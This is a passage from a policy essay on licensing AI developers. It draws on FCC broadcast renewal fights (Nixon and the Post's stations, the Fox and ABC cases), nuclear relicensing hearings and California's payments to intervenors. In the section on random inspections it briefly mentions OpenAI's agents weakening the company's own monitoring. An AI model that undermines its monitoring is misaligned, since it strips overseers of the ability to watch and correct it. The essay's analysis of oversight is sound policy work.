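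Advocacy groups would vary as much as they did in San Francisco. A patients' association might ask for better medical warnings, which would help every user. Another group might want the model to treat its political opinions more favourably, or want its own members appointed to review the model's answers. The FCC's principle that a station could not give away control of its programmes would help here. A developer should remain responsible for its model's safety whatever it has promised a petitioner, and should not be able to defend a bad decision by saying that a citizens' group agreed to it.

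Settlements would also be harder for the public to judge than they were in broadcasting. Anyone in San Francisco could turn on KGO and see whether the Cantonese film had appeared. If Halden settled with Tri-County, the hospital group, it might correct the fault on Tri-County's systems and leave other hospitals exposed. The agreement could also make the logs of the intrusions confidential, and Tri-County would have no reason to object once its own problem was fixed.

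For this reason, withdrawing a petition should end only the petitioner's part in the case. The regulator should keep the sworn evidence and decide for itself whether that evidence still raises a question about the licence. Other objectors continued the KDND case after Jennifer Strange's family settled. An AI regulator could not count on a second challenger having the same evidence, because only the victim and the developer would know what had happened in most AI incidents.

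## Use of licence renewal to put political pressure on licensees

A pending renewal gives leverage to anybody who can influence the decision, including the president. Officials who dislike a station's news can put pressure on it without taking away its licence, by hinting that renewal will be difficult or leaving an accusation open for years. The public's right to object can make this easier, because a petition gives officials a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do.

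### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

Clay Whitehead first announced the White House's plan for longer licences in a speech in Indianapolis on 18 December 1972. The plan offered stations five-year terms and more protection from rival applicants, but it would hold them responsible for all their programmes, including those a network supplied. Whitehead accused network news of "ideological plugola", a play on the trade's word for secret on-air promotion, and warned that managers who let network bias pass would have to answer for it at renewal.

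Whitehead addressed the warning to local stations because the FCC did not license networks. A station that feared for its licence might complain to its network or drop a programme, so the government could pressure network news without issuing an order that the networks could challenge in court. Broadcasters had heard the offer and the threat together, although Congress did not pass the bill.

President Nixon also targeted the Washington Post in particular. On 15 September 1972, he told aides in a taped conversation that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate coverage, and pointed out that it had a television licence to renew. The Post's parent company owned two Florida stations, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami. Around the start of 1973, four groups filed competing applications for the stations' licences. George Champion Jr., who led one of the Jacksonville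 groups, had been the Florida finance chairman of Nixon's re-election campaign.

The tape is good evidence of what Nixon wanted, but it does not prove that he arranged the challenges. Rivals had commercial reasons to want a profitable station, and WJXT had made enemies of its own. In 1970 one of its reporters uncovered an old speech in which G. Harrold Carswell, Nixon's nominee to the Supreme Court, endorsed white supremacy, and the Senate later rejected him.

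The Post kept both licences. Katharine Graham, its publisher, later wrote that the defence cost well over $1 million and that the company's shares fell from $38 to about $17. The general slump in share prices in 1973 and 1974 probably caused part of that fall. But investors could worry about the challenges without knowing whether the White House was behind them.

Nixon had to wait until the Post's licences were about to expire. Congress has since abolished competing applications at renewal, which the Post's challengers used. But the FCC can still order an early renewal, so officials can choose the date.

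### The Fox petition and three revived complaints

On 3 July 2023, a volunteer group called the Media and Democracy Project petitioned the FCC to deny renewal to WTXF, a Fox-owned television station in Philadelphia. Members who regularly watched the station joined the petition, which gave the group standing. The petition relied on the FCC's character policy and the findings of a Delaware state court.

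The court's ruling came in a defamation suit that Dominion, a voting-machine company, had brought against the cable channel Fox News and its parent company. According to the Media and Democracy Project's later *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus*, the judge found that Fox had falsely claimed that Dominion rigged the 2020 presidential election, changed vote counts with its software, belonged to a company founded in Venezuela to rig elections, and paid kickbacks to officials. The judge left the question of Fox's intent for a trial, but Fox settled before one took place, reportedly for $787 million. The group asked the FCC to hold a hearing on what Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch, who ran the parent company, had known.

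The group had better evidence than most challengers because a court had already established that the statements were false, but it still had to connect them to the station. FCC staff rejected the petition and renewed the licence on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to the FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), the main reason was that there was no evidence that WTXF had broadcast any of the cable programmes at issue, and the FCC does not license cable networks.

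On the same day, FCC staff rejected three complaints about coverage of the 2024 election. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, had filed them against stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, defended all four decisions as protecting the First Amendment. Six days later, after President Trump had taken office and made Brendan Carr chairman, the staff revived the three complaints but left the Fox decision in place.

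| Station | Objection | Request to the FCC | 16 January 2025 | 22 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTXF (Fox) | False claims about the 2020 election on Fox's cable channel | Hold a hearing on renewal | Petition denied, licence renewed | No change |
| WPVI (ABC) | Fact-checking of Trump during a debate | Reprimand the station | Denied | Revived |
| WCBS (CBS) | Editing of an interview with Kamala Harris | Investigate | Denied | Revived |
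| WNBC (NBC) | A 90-second appearance by Harris on *Saturday Night Live* | Fine the station | Denied | Revived |

The FCC explains the difference by pointing out that the Fox petition had been pending for a year and a half and that the staff had compiled a record on it. The other complaints were only two to four months old, concerned programmes the stations themselves had broadcast, and in the FCC's view had been dismissed before anyone had investigated them properly. These differences are real and might justify reviving the three complaints while leaving the Fox decision in place.

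The Media and Democracy Project appealed to the full Commission on 18 February 2025. Communications Daily's *Media and Democracy Project Appeals Dismissal of WTXF Petition* (2025) reported its argument that the staff's decision was "politically manipulated" and gave "a patina of impartiality" to the dismissal of the other complaints. The accusation was against Rosenworcel's FCC, which had at least treated all four objections alike. Carr's FCC did not answer the appeal. The group wrote to ask for a decision after more than a year and again in May 2026, but received no reply.

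The group could not go straight to court, because the D.C. Circuit reviews the Commission's decisions, not its staff's. The Commission could therefore prevent an appeal by doing nothing. On 14 July 2026 (NewsDirect, *Media and Democracy Project Files Mandamus Petition to Compel FCC Action*, 2026), the group asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order that would make the Commission decide, or for discovery into the reasons for the delay if the judges wanted to know more first. Alfred Sikes, a former Republican chairman of the FCC, and Ervin Duggan, a former Democratic commissioner, supported the request (NewsDirect, *FCC Veterans File Amicus Supporting Media and Democracy Project*, 2026).

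Recent rulings in a dispute over the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna offer support to both sides on whether a court should order the Commission to decide a delayed appeal. In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) described the Commission's duty to rule on such appeals as a "nondiscretionary obligation". In July the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to order a decision after a three-month delay, partly because another court's injunction was already protecting the challengers, and confirmed that they could not bypass the Commission. The Fox appeal, by contrast, had been pending for seventeen months with no injunction in place. The Media and Democracy Project also argued that the court should tolerate less delay when an agency deals quickly with similar cases.

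The group's best argument doesn't depend on proving that the FCC is protecting Fox. Even if the petition deserved to fail, the FCC could have explained why in a few pages and let a court check the reasoning.

### The early review of ABC's stations

On 28 April 2026 FCC staff ordered ABC, which belongs to the Walt Disney Company, to apply within thirty days to renew the licences of all eight of its television stations. The licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. According to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the FCC had not ordered an early renewal for more than half a century until the day before, when it ordered Bridge News to apply for one.

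An FCC rule allows the agency to order an early renewal application when one is "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The investigation here concerned Disney's employment practices. In March 2025 Carr had told the company that the FCC would examine whether its diversity programmes discriminated by race or sex, citing reports of racial quotas for writers, directors and crew, fellowships restricted to certain groups, and bonuses tied to diversity targets. Disney produced about 6,000 pages in 2025 and more than 4,000 in spring 2026. The FCC considered the second response, of 21 April, seriously deficient because Disney had decided for itself to limit what it would provide about the wider company. The FCC issued the order a week later.

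It also came a day after Trump told ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the president and first lady, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). In an earlier dispute, in September 2025, Kimmel criticised how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr then said of possible action by the companies, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back the following week. Republican senators including Ted Cruz and Rand Paul criticised Carr's remarks.

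ABC filed its applications under protest on 28 May, and the FCC opened them to petitions and received six. Two, from the conservative groups Center for American Rights and America First Legal, dealt specifically with alleged discrimination at Disney. According to ABC, some petitioners also objected to the political affiliations of guests on its programmes.

Many others defended the stations. Leventoff, Sanders and colleagues (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union and three other free-speech organisations, argued that the timing of the order indicated retaliation. Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the FCC to withdraw it. A bipartisan group of former FCC commissioners and senior officials called the review "an assault on free speech disguised as regulatory process". The FCC also received more than 150,000 short comments, most of them in favour of renewal, after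 the stations broadcast commercials with a code linking to the FCC's website. Such comments are weak evidence of whether a station has obeyed employment law, but they show how easily a popular licensee can outnumber its challengers. An AI developer could send the same request to hundreds of millions of users through its own product.

The review soon extended beyond employment. On 16 July ABC chose not to broadcast a prime-time address by Trump, who said during the speech that ABC and NBC should lose their licences for not carrying it. Carr then said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in the renewals. The FCC was already investigating whether *The View*, an ABC talk show, was exempt from the rule that stations must offer rival candidates equal time. It had asked for the hosts' messages to a producer and lists of their political donations.

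Disney sued on 18 August, arguing that the FCC was punishing ABC for its programmes and that the employment investigation was a pretext. It also claimed that the law did not allow the FCC to grant a renewal so early, so the review could only go against the stations or remain unresolved. The FCC denied this and said it would grant the applications if the stations met the statutory test.

The FCC made three main arguments against the lawsuit. The first was that Congress had sent licence disputes to the courts of appeals, so a district judge could not hear the case. ABC relied on a D.C. Circuit (2025) decision in a case where Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, accused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of retaliating against it. The FCC replied that the law governing the FTC does not send disputes to the courts of appeals in the same way.

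The FCC's second answer was about causation, because to win a retaliation claim, a company must show that the government would not have acted without the improper motive. The FCC pointed out that it had begun the employment investigation months before Carr said anything about Kimmel. Carr had told an interviewer, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should", but the FCC said he was talking about the investigation. It also cited Bridge News as proof that it had not singled out ABC.

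The chronology is the FCC's strongest argument, but it shows only that the Kimmel dispute did not start the investigation. ABC mainly objected to the decision to put eight licences at risk, which came much later. The FCC had other ways to obtain documents, and the rule required the early applications to be essential, not merely useful. The comparison with Bridge News is also weak, because the FCC was investigating that company for unauthorised transfers of control, which bear directly on who holds the licence.

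Third, the FCC argued that the review did no serious harm, since the stations could keep broadcasting during it and any appeal. ABC said that no political candidate had appeared on *The View* since February 2026, and that it had passed over several possible candidates and held back clips it would normally have shown. The FCC replied that these were ABC's own choices. ABC also claimed that fear of retaliation had led it to stream Trump's July address online. The FCC's answer to this was stronger, because ABC had done the same with an address by President Biden in 2022.

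Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington did not immediately stop the review. In August she scheduled a hearing for the week of 5 October, or sooner if the FCC ordered its own hearing on the licences, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*. At the October hearing, an ABC lawyer said the company was being made to wait with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026).

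On 25 November AliKhan blocked the review while the lawsuit continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*, 2026) and refused to dismiss the case (Lindsay, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order, Spikes FCC Lawsuit Dismissal Effort*, 2026). She called it "not a close case" and wrote that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders". Carr said the FCC would appeal (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026).

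### Delay, selective enforcement and pretext

The Fox and ABC cases involve three kinds of abuse, and a safeguard against one will not necessarily prevent the others.

The FCC can choose which cases to delay. It has not ruled on the Fox appeal, which leaves WTXF with a renewed licence and the challengers without a decision. The revived complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station was also still undecided when Disney sued, but that delay hurts the licensee, which still faces an unresolved accusation. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, wrote of that investigation that "the process is the punishment". Delay is hard to challenge because agencies are often slow for innocent reasons, as the FCC was for decades with KOKS. The best evidence of abuse is usually a comparison with similar cases, which outsiders can make only if the regulator publishes what it is doing in each.

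Selective enforcement is different because the violation may be real. Free Press, a media-policy group, pointed out that the broadcaster Sinclair agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 to settle a federal race-discrimination case, and that the FCC did not threaten its licences. Carr has also focused more on equal time on television than on talk radio, where conservative hosts are prominent. If Disney did discriminate, neither comparison would excuse it. But when many companies may have broken a rule, being able to choose which ones to pursue gives the regulator political power.

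The third danger is that a petition gives officials a pretext. The FCC invited the petitions against ABC after ordering the early review, so they cannot have caused it. But in court the FCC cited the two petitions about discrimination as evidence that the review was producing useful information. The Center for American Rights, which filed one of those two, had also supplied the complaints that the FCC revived in January 2025. A friendly group can therefore give an official both an accusation to start with and a public record to justify continuing.

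The abuse comes from what officials do with petitions, such as acting quickly on some while ignoring others, or using an accusation about hiring to punish a licensee for a joke. The petitions themselves are not improper. The Center for American Rights used the same right as the church that challenged WLBT, and the FCC should judge its evidence without regard to its politics. Forbidding petitions from political groups wouldn't help, since the Media and Democracy Project would probably be among the first excluded.

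The government also gets more concessions from companies that need its approval for something new. According to ABC, the FCC approved recent mergers involving Verizon and Charter Communications after the companies made concessions on diversity programmes. ABC was not waiting for approval of anything, so it could sue without putting an approval at risk. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model would be in a weaker position than ABC, as McGraw-Hill was.

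### Political pressure on AI developers

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, although no licensing law was in place. ARI called these steps de facto licensing. Both may have had good security reasons, given what such models can do in a cyberattack, but an outsider could not easily tell a justified restriction from a favour or a punishment. ABC received a written order that cited a rule, and the public could read the petitions and the replies. When the government only asks a developer to wait, there may be no order to appeal against and no record to comment on. Other developers can only guess what they must do to avoid the same request.

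A formal licence could reduce political pressure as well as increase it. With published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, Anthropic, OpenAI and their critics could have argued about the stated grounds for a decision. But a licence would also give officials permanent leverage over every developer, including those whose models raise no urgent concern.

Each of the three abuses would probably be more effective in AI than in broadcasting. Delay does little harm to a station while it stays on the air, but if a new model needs approval before release, a regulator can punish the developer by doing nothing. The injunction that protected ABC came 211 days after the FCC's order, which is long enough for OpenAI to release three main models at its 2025 rate.

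Selective enforcement would be easy because safety standards are demanding and the science is unsettled. If METR could find serious gaps in Anthropic's risk report, an unfriendly regulator could probably find some in any developer's. It could then act against the developer that had displeased the president and only warn the others.

A pretext would also be harder to expose with AI models. The FCC had to explain why hiring records required an early review of ABC's licences, and that explanation was open to ridicule. An official who wanted to hold back a model could cite a risk of biological weapons and say that the evidence was secret. The claim might be true, and a judge would be much more reluctant to overrule it than to rule against the FCC to protect a talk show.

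Officials would have political reasons to use licence renewal to put pressure on AI developers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A government may set terms for what it buys, but if the same officials also decided whether a developer could serve the public, they could apply similar terms to the chatbots everyone uses, perhaps without writing them down. They could easily begin with a petition from a group that had collected a few hundred biased answers.

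### Whether the First Amendment would protect a developer

A developer would have some of the protection that ABC had. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for criticising the government, whatever the company makes. If an agency delayed a developer's licence because its chief executive had opposed the president's policies, the developer could bring the same kind of retaliation claim as Disney. The court would not have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

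Whether a model's output is protected speech would matter if the government objected to the answers themselves. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot. The argument against protection is that no person chooses or intends the particular words a model produces. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social-media platform's selection of posts as expressive, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the selection might not be expressive if the company left the judgement to an AI system.

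The argument for First Amendment protection seems stronger, at least for political subjects. Developers train models to follow policies about what to say, and a government that dictated those policies would control what millions of people read. The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive information. A court could accept these arguments and still allow a regulator to require safeguards against theft, or to stop a model from giving instructions for making a pathogen.

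Broadcasters have less First Amendment protection than newspapers. The FCC relied on *Red Lion* in the ABC case, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that nobody has a First Amendment right to a broadcast licence. That argument depends on the scarcity of frequencies.

The nearest equivalent in AI to scarce broadcast frequencies is computing power. The most advanced chips are in short supply, and only a few companies can afford enough of them to train a frontier model. But this scarcity is economic, and the government does not allocate the chips. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that few people could afford to start a newspaper and still struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. It refused to extend the broadcast rule to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997.

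An AI licensing law therefore could not rely on the constitutional basis for broadcast licensing. Congress would have to justify it by the danger of the activity, which would become harder as licence conditions moved from physical or digital security towards the content of answers. This limit is helpful because the FCC's broad "public interest" standard gave Carr room to treat ABC's decision about a presidential address as relevant to its licences, and a court would probably not allow an AI regulator the same discretion.

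### How independent an AI regulator could be

The Communications Act does not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss FCC commissioners, although they come from both parties and serve fixed terms. Many people describe the FCC as an independent agency, but Carr told a Senate committee in December 2025 that it was not, and his conduct in the ABC case was consistent with that view.

Congress could give an AI commission more protection by letting the president dismiss its members only for neglect or misconduct, but an AI licensing law should not depend on such a clause. The FTC's law contains one, and Trump still dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without claiming that she had done anything wrong. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect before hearing argument on whether it was lawful.

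Justice Neil Gorsuch connected that case to the FCC in a concurring opinion in June 2026. According to ABC, he cited the threats over Kimmel as an example of what a powerful agency might do to a "business out of favor with the party in control of the White House". If a president can dismiss the members of an AI commission at will, the commission's decisions about a developer will tend to follow the president's wishes, even without an order.

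A bipartisan commission might still help, because a dissenting member can tell the public what is happening, as Gomez did. But it can do little more if the chairman's staff make the decisions. The staff, not the commissioners, ordered the early review of ABC and revived the complaints against the three networks. A president can also weaken a commission by leaving seats empty; two of the FCC's five seats were vacant when Disney sued.

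### The protection that courts gave ABC

Supporters of licensing can reply that the system worked. The president demanded that ABC lose its licences, the FCC began a process that could have led to that, and a judge stopped it before any station lost a day of broadcasting. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge blocks FCC from threatening ABC* (2026) called the ruling a victory for all broadcasters. The ruling may make future officials more cautious, and an AI developer could cite it. The WTXF petitioners could at least ask a court for help too.

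This is a serious reply, but ABC had unusual advantages. Trump and Carr had made their threats in public, often on television or social media, which gave Disney's lawyers a lot of evidence. An official who made no public threats and cited a technical fault in a safety test would leave much less. Disney also had $94 billion in annual revenue. The FCC itself argued that Disney's resources made it better able than a small nonprofit to bear an investigation, which is true, but also a reason to worry about licensees with fewer resources.

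A court can't protect a licensee that gives in to political pressure before anybody sues, and KCBS, a California radio station, may have done so. After the FCC began investigating its reports on where immigration agents were, the station demoted an anchor and reduced its political programming, according to an Associated Press report that ABC cited.

The injunction stopped the early renewal, but the FCC pointed out that Disney had not asked the court to end the employment investigation or the inquiry into *The View*. ABC's managers therefore still have reasons to think about the FCC when they choose guests. An AI developer that won a similar case might return to its normal renewal schedule and still worry about how its model answers questions about the president.

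## Ways to make public challenges stronger

Many broadcast petitions failed because challengers could not see the licensee's records, ran out of money, or waited years for a ruling. These failures had little to do with whether the complaint was true. In its 1979 study of the FCC, GAO proposed rebuilding the licensing process, starting by abolishing renewal.

### GAO's plan for licences that never expire

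GAO asked Congress to make six changes:

- Licences would last indefinitely, though the FCC could put a station on probation for a fixed period at any time.
- The FCC would choose stations at random and inspect them in the field.
- Anyone with standing could petition at any time for the FCC to revoke a licence.
- In a revocation case the licensee would carry the burden of proof, unless the FCC assigned it to another party.
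- The FCC would no longer have to compare competing applicants in a full hearing.
- A lottery or an auction would decide who received new licences and revoked ones.

In 1927 Congress limited licences to three years, partly to stop stations from treating their frequencies as property. By 1979 owners hardly ever lost a licence and could sell one at a large profit, so in GAO's view they already had something very like property. That description was fair, but it was a weak argument for abolishing the fixed term, because Congress could instead have made renewal a real test.

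GAO's survey gave only modest support to the industry's argument that short licence terms made stations hard to run. About a fifth of managers said the three-year limit had substantially harmed their plans for facilities, and 8% said the same about hiring and keeping staff.

The case for random inspections was stronger. The FCC was reviewing about 3,000 renewal applications a year, mostly on paper in Washington. GAO calculated that a random sample of 385 stations would be enough to estimate the compliance rate among all 8,194 commercial stations to within five percentage points. Inspectors could visit those stations instead of reading what the licensees had written about themselves. A station that didn't know when an inspector might come would also have a reason to obey the rules all the time.

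In return for indefinite licences, licensees would face petitions at any time. The Communications Act did not let the public petition for revocation, and it put the burden of proof on the FCC. GAO wanted to use the burden of proof from renewal hearings instead. Public-interest groups had told GAO that they cared more about access to the licensing process than about the length of the term, and one had proposed much the same combination of indefinite licences, random inspections and petitions at any time.

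But GAO's six changes would not have solved two old problems. A petitioner would still have needed specific facts to get a hearing, and the FCC would still have had no deadline in place of the expiry date.

GAO had proposed making broadcasters' licences more secure but also easier for the public to challenge. Congress adopted mainly the parts that made a licence safer to hold. It lengthened the term twice, abolished competing applications at renewal, and in 1997 told the FCC to auction most new commercial licences. It never gave the public a right to petition for revocation or moved the burden of proof to the licensee.

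The random inspections are the most useful part of the plan for AI, though they would need a different design. There are few enough frontier developers to inspect them all, so an inspector could choose training runs, dates or batches of agent logs at random within each company. An inspector might have found OpenAI's agents weakening the company's monitoring, and a developer that expected such an inspection would have more reason to look for such problems itself.

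The right to petition at any time is riskier. The FCC had to rely on a rarely used rule to review ABC's licences early. Under GAO's plan, a group friendly to the president could have petitioned for revocation the day after he complained about a comedian, and if the FCC had opened a case, ABC would have carried the burden of proof. An AI law could reduce this danger by keeping a yearly renewal date and accepting petitions between renewals only if they present new sworn evidence. The burden should pass to the developer only once that evidence makes a prima facie case.

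### How opponents of a nuclear reactor get a hearing

People who challenge a nuclear reactor's licence are in much the same position as people challenging an AI developer's licence would be. The dispute is technical, the company has the engineers and the records, and an accident could hurt people who have never bought its electricity. Reactor licences also expire. The first lasts 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew it for up to 20 years at a time.

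An opponent needs standing and at least one admissible "contention". People who live within about 50 miles of the reactor usually have standing. For a contention to be admissible under section 2.309 of the NRC rules of practice, the opponent must state a specific issue, explain its basis, and show that it is within the scope of the proceeding and matters to a finding the NRC has to make. The opponent must also supply supporting facts or expert opinion and identify the parts of the application that are wrong or missing. A licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit the contention and, if it does, hears the evidence.

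Few opponents could meet the NRC's test without an expert. But an expert's reasoned opinion can support a contention there, whereas the FCC requires sworn facts from someone with personal knowledge. Under the NRC's test, an engineer's analysis might have been enough to support the prediction about Halden's next model in the invented Tri-County petition, if the engineer had information to analyse.

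Opponents of a reactor's licence renewal can look for a missing inspection or a bad assumption without getting inside the plant, because the company must file a long technical account of how it will manage ageing parts, and most of it is public. An AI developer would have to publish a comparable account of its precautions before contentions would be much use.

The nuclear test was once easier to meet. The NRC's predecessor chose trial-type hearings in the 1950s because it believed that sworn testimony and cross-examination would build public confidence. NRC (1999) also cites a study that traced the choice to a fear that the agency's job of promoting nuclear power would bias its judgement of safety. Hearings grew longer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1989 the agency began to require challengers to provide supporting facts or expert opinion and show a "genuine dispute"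 with the applicant. The agency's lawyers wrote in a 2013 history for the commissioners that the change was meant to prevent abuses of intervention.

Renewal reviews are also narrow. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor License Renewal* (2013) explained that the NRC considers ageing equipment and some environmental effects but leaves security and emergency planning to its everyday regulation. A neighbour who mainly fears a terrorist attack or a failed evacuation therefore cannot raise an admissible contention about it at renewal, however good the evidence.

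### What reactor challengers gained without winning

The NRC has renewed the licences of most American reactors and has never refused a renewal because of a contention. Few contentions in renewal cases reach testimony. The best-known exceptions concerned Oyster Creek in New Jersey, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, Vermont Yankee, and Indian Point in New York. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, warns in its guidance for activists that trying to get a licence denied is "likely to be futile".

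Opponents of a licence renewal often have to argue against the regulator's staff as well as the company. Two groups, Ohio Nuclear-Free Network and Beyond Nuclear, challenged the licence renewal of the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio with three contentions. In December 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff accepted that the groups had standing but opposed their request for a hearing.

The Oyster Creek challengers lost, but the plant ended up with a better inspection plan than the one they had attacked. In 2005, six citizens' groups complained that the owner had no adequate plan to keep checking for corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor. The owner then promised periodic ultrasonic measurements. The board treated the original complaint as moot and admitted a narrower one about whether the measurements would be frequent enough. It decided for the owner after a hearing in 2007,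 and the NRC renewed the licence in 2009. WMAL had responded to its challengers in the same way as the plant's owner when it carried out a new survey.

New York State had far more money and expertise to bring against Indian Point. In 2013 a licensing board ruled on nine contentions from the state and two environmental groups, deciding eight for the owner, Entergy, and one, about electrical transformers, for the state. The commissioners later reversed the transformer ruling. But the litigation continued, and in January 2017 Entergy agreed to close the plant by 2021 if New York dropped its opposition. Entergy blamed low electricity prices, and the state had other ways to put pressure on the company, including a water permit. The closure is therefore better evidence that New York had bargaining power than that the plant was dangerous.

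Oyster Creek is the better model for AI, because the challengers' main achievement was a repair that protected everybody nearby. The Indian Point case, though, suggests that states would make strong AI petitioners, because they can afford experts and a state attorney general would probably find it easier to get into court than a citizen who feared a catastrophe.

### Faster nuclear hearings in 2026

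The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) described the NRC's hearings as lengthy and costly, and said they had sometimes focused on issues with little bearing on safety. Congress and President Trump had told the agency to speed up. On 30 October it announced a final rule meant to complete most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Each hearing notice must give the date by which the NRC intends to finish.

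Much of the saving comes from starting hearings earlier, which an AI regulator should copy. Hearings used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Under the new rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, while the staff are still working. In an AI case, a challenger could question the developer while the regulator was still testing the model.

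Other changes in the NRC's March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would suit AI less well. They required opponents to supply more evidence with their first filing, reduced discovery, and applied a stricter test to contentions filed after a set date. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the proposal did not materially change the tests for standing and contentions. But a citizens' group would have to find and pay its expert sooner, before it knew whether it would get a hearing. The NRC justified reducing discovery on the grounds that technology has made more information available. That may be true of reactor applications, but not of what happens inside an AI developer.

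### How California pays challengers

Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying people who challenge reactors. In California, people who take part in cases before the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity, gas and water companies, can be paid. To qualify, a participant must show that the cost of taking part would cause significant financial hardship and that it made a substantial contribution to the decision, though it need not win the whole case. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers.

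The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network (TURN). Sforza reported in *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities* that TURN asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million. That is about $6 million a year, which helps support 12 lawyers and five policy analysts who take part in about 100 cases in a typical year. TURN credits itself with helping to stop Southern California Edison from charging customers $85 million for tree trimming, and to cut utilities' profit rates by $400 million. These are TURN's own figures, and other parties may have made the same arguments. But if its work was decisive for only a tenth of those savings, customers still gained almost twice what they paid.

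The payments are slow, though. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, claimed $481,535 in February 2024, and CPUC staff still had the claim 17 months later, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025). In June 2026, CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) included a $403,164 claim that the Green Power Institute had filed in December 2024. TURN can perhaps wait that long, since a single claim of its can exceed $3 million, but a new group with one expert to pay may not be able to.

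California's separate programme for insurance-rate cases has drawn a different criticism, that nearly all its money goes to one group. Consumer Watchdog received $1,427,280.80 in 2025, or 96.78% of the total (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The only other recipient got $47,500 (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Ricardo Lara, the state's insurance commissioner, had proposed changes to spread the money among more groups (Insurance Journal, 2026). When one organisation brings nearly all the challenges, its priorities determine which complaints the regulator hears. The concentration doesn't prove that Consumer Watchdog was overpaid, since rate cases need specialists and few groups have them.

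Frontier AI would probably have the same problem, because few people outside the developers know how to test the models. A fund of $6 million a year, raised from licence fees, would cost the developers very little. It should pay for part of the work in advance so that new groups can take part, and it should pay for useful contributions whether or not the regulator renews the licence. Oyster Creek's challengers would have deserved some payment under that rule. Rival developers should get nothing from the fund, since they can pay for their own challenges.

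### Getting evidence to an AI challenger

WMAL's challengers could not see the station's personnel files, and money alone would not have changed that. The most direct remedy is a protective order, which lets named people see confidential evidence on condition that they use it only in the case. The NRC is less rigid than the FCC about access before a hearing, and its rules let "potential parties" request access to some sensitive information. An AI regulator could similarly let a petitioner's expert read the relevant test records once the petitioner has raised a specific question.

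The danger is that the records could leak. A trade secret could be worth billions to a rival, and a record of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help criminals. The regulator should exclude rivals' employees, make experts read the records in a secure room, and never let them take away a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Lawyers would argue over who qualified and what was relevant, which might add several weeks to a case. That delay is reasonable for a dispute about one fault, but it would be too much if every petitioner could ask for everything.

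A protective order helps only a challenger who already suspects something. Outsiders need compulsory disclosure of incidents and evaluation results to find grounds for suspicion. A public register would put open and secretive developers under the same duty to disclose. Developers should have to report an incident without delay, but they should be able to withhold technical details that would help attackers until they have repaired the fault. The register would also give developers a reason to define incidents narrowly, and random inspections of their logs are the best way to counter that.

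Some of the most important evidence will still be known only to employees, as the former employee knew about Halden's unfinished tests. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A licensing law could go further and let current and former staff file sealed affidavits with the regulator. The regulator would check their identities and could tell the petitioner that sworn evidence existed without naming the witness.

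Employee affidavits would help challengers prove what a developer knew and intended, which broadcast challengers rarely managed to do. But an angry employee might exaggerate, and a foreign spy might use an affidavit to pass company secrets out legally, so affidavits should go to the regulator and not straight to the petitioner. The developer must get a chance to answer the substance of the accusation, but those details may identify the accuser if, for example, they concern a meeting that only three people attended.

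### Evaluators with a right to petition, and a public advocate

Specialist evaluators have information that citizens' groups cannot get. METR saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but it could do no more with its criticisms than publish them. If the regulator accredited such organisations and gave them a right to petition, officials would have to answer those criticisms in a ruling. The evaluator could file the sensitive parts of its petition under seal.

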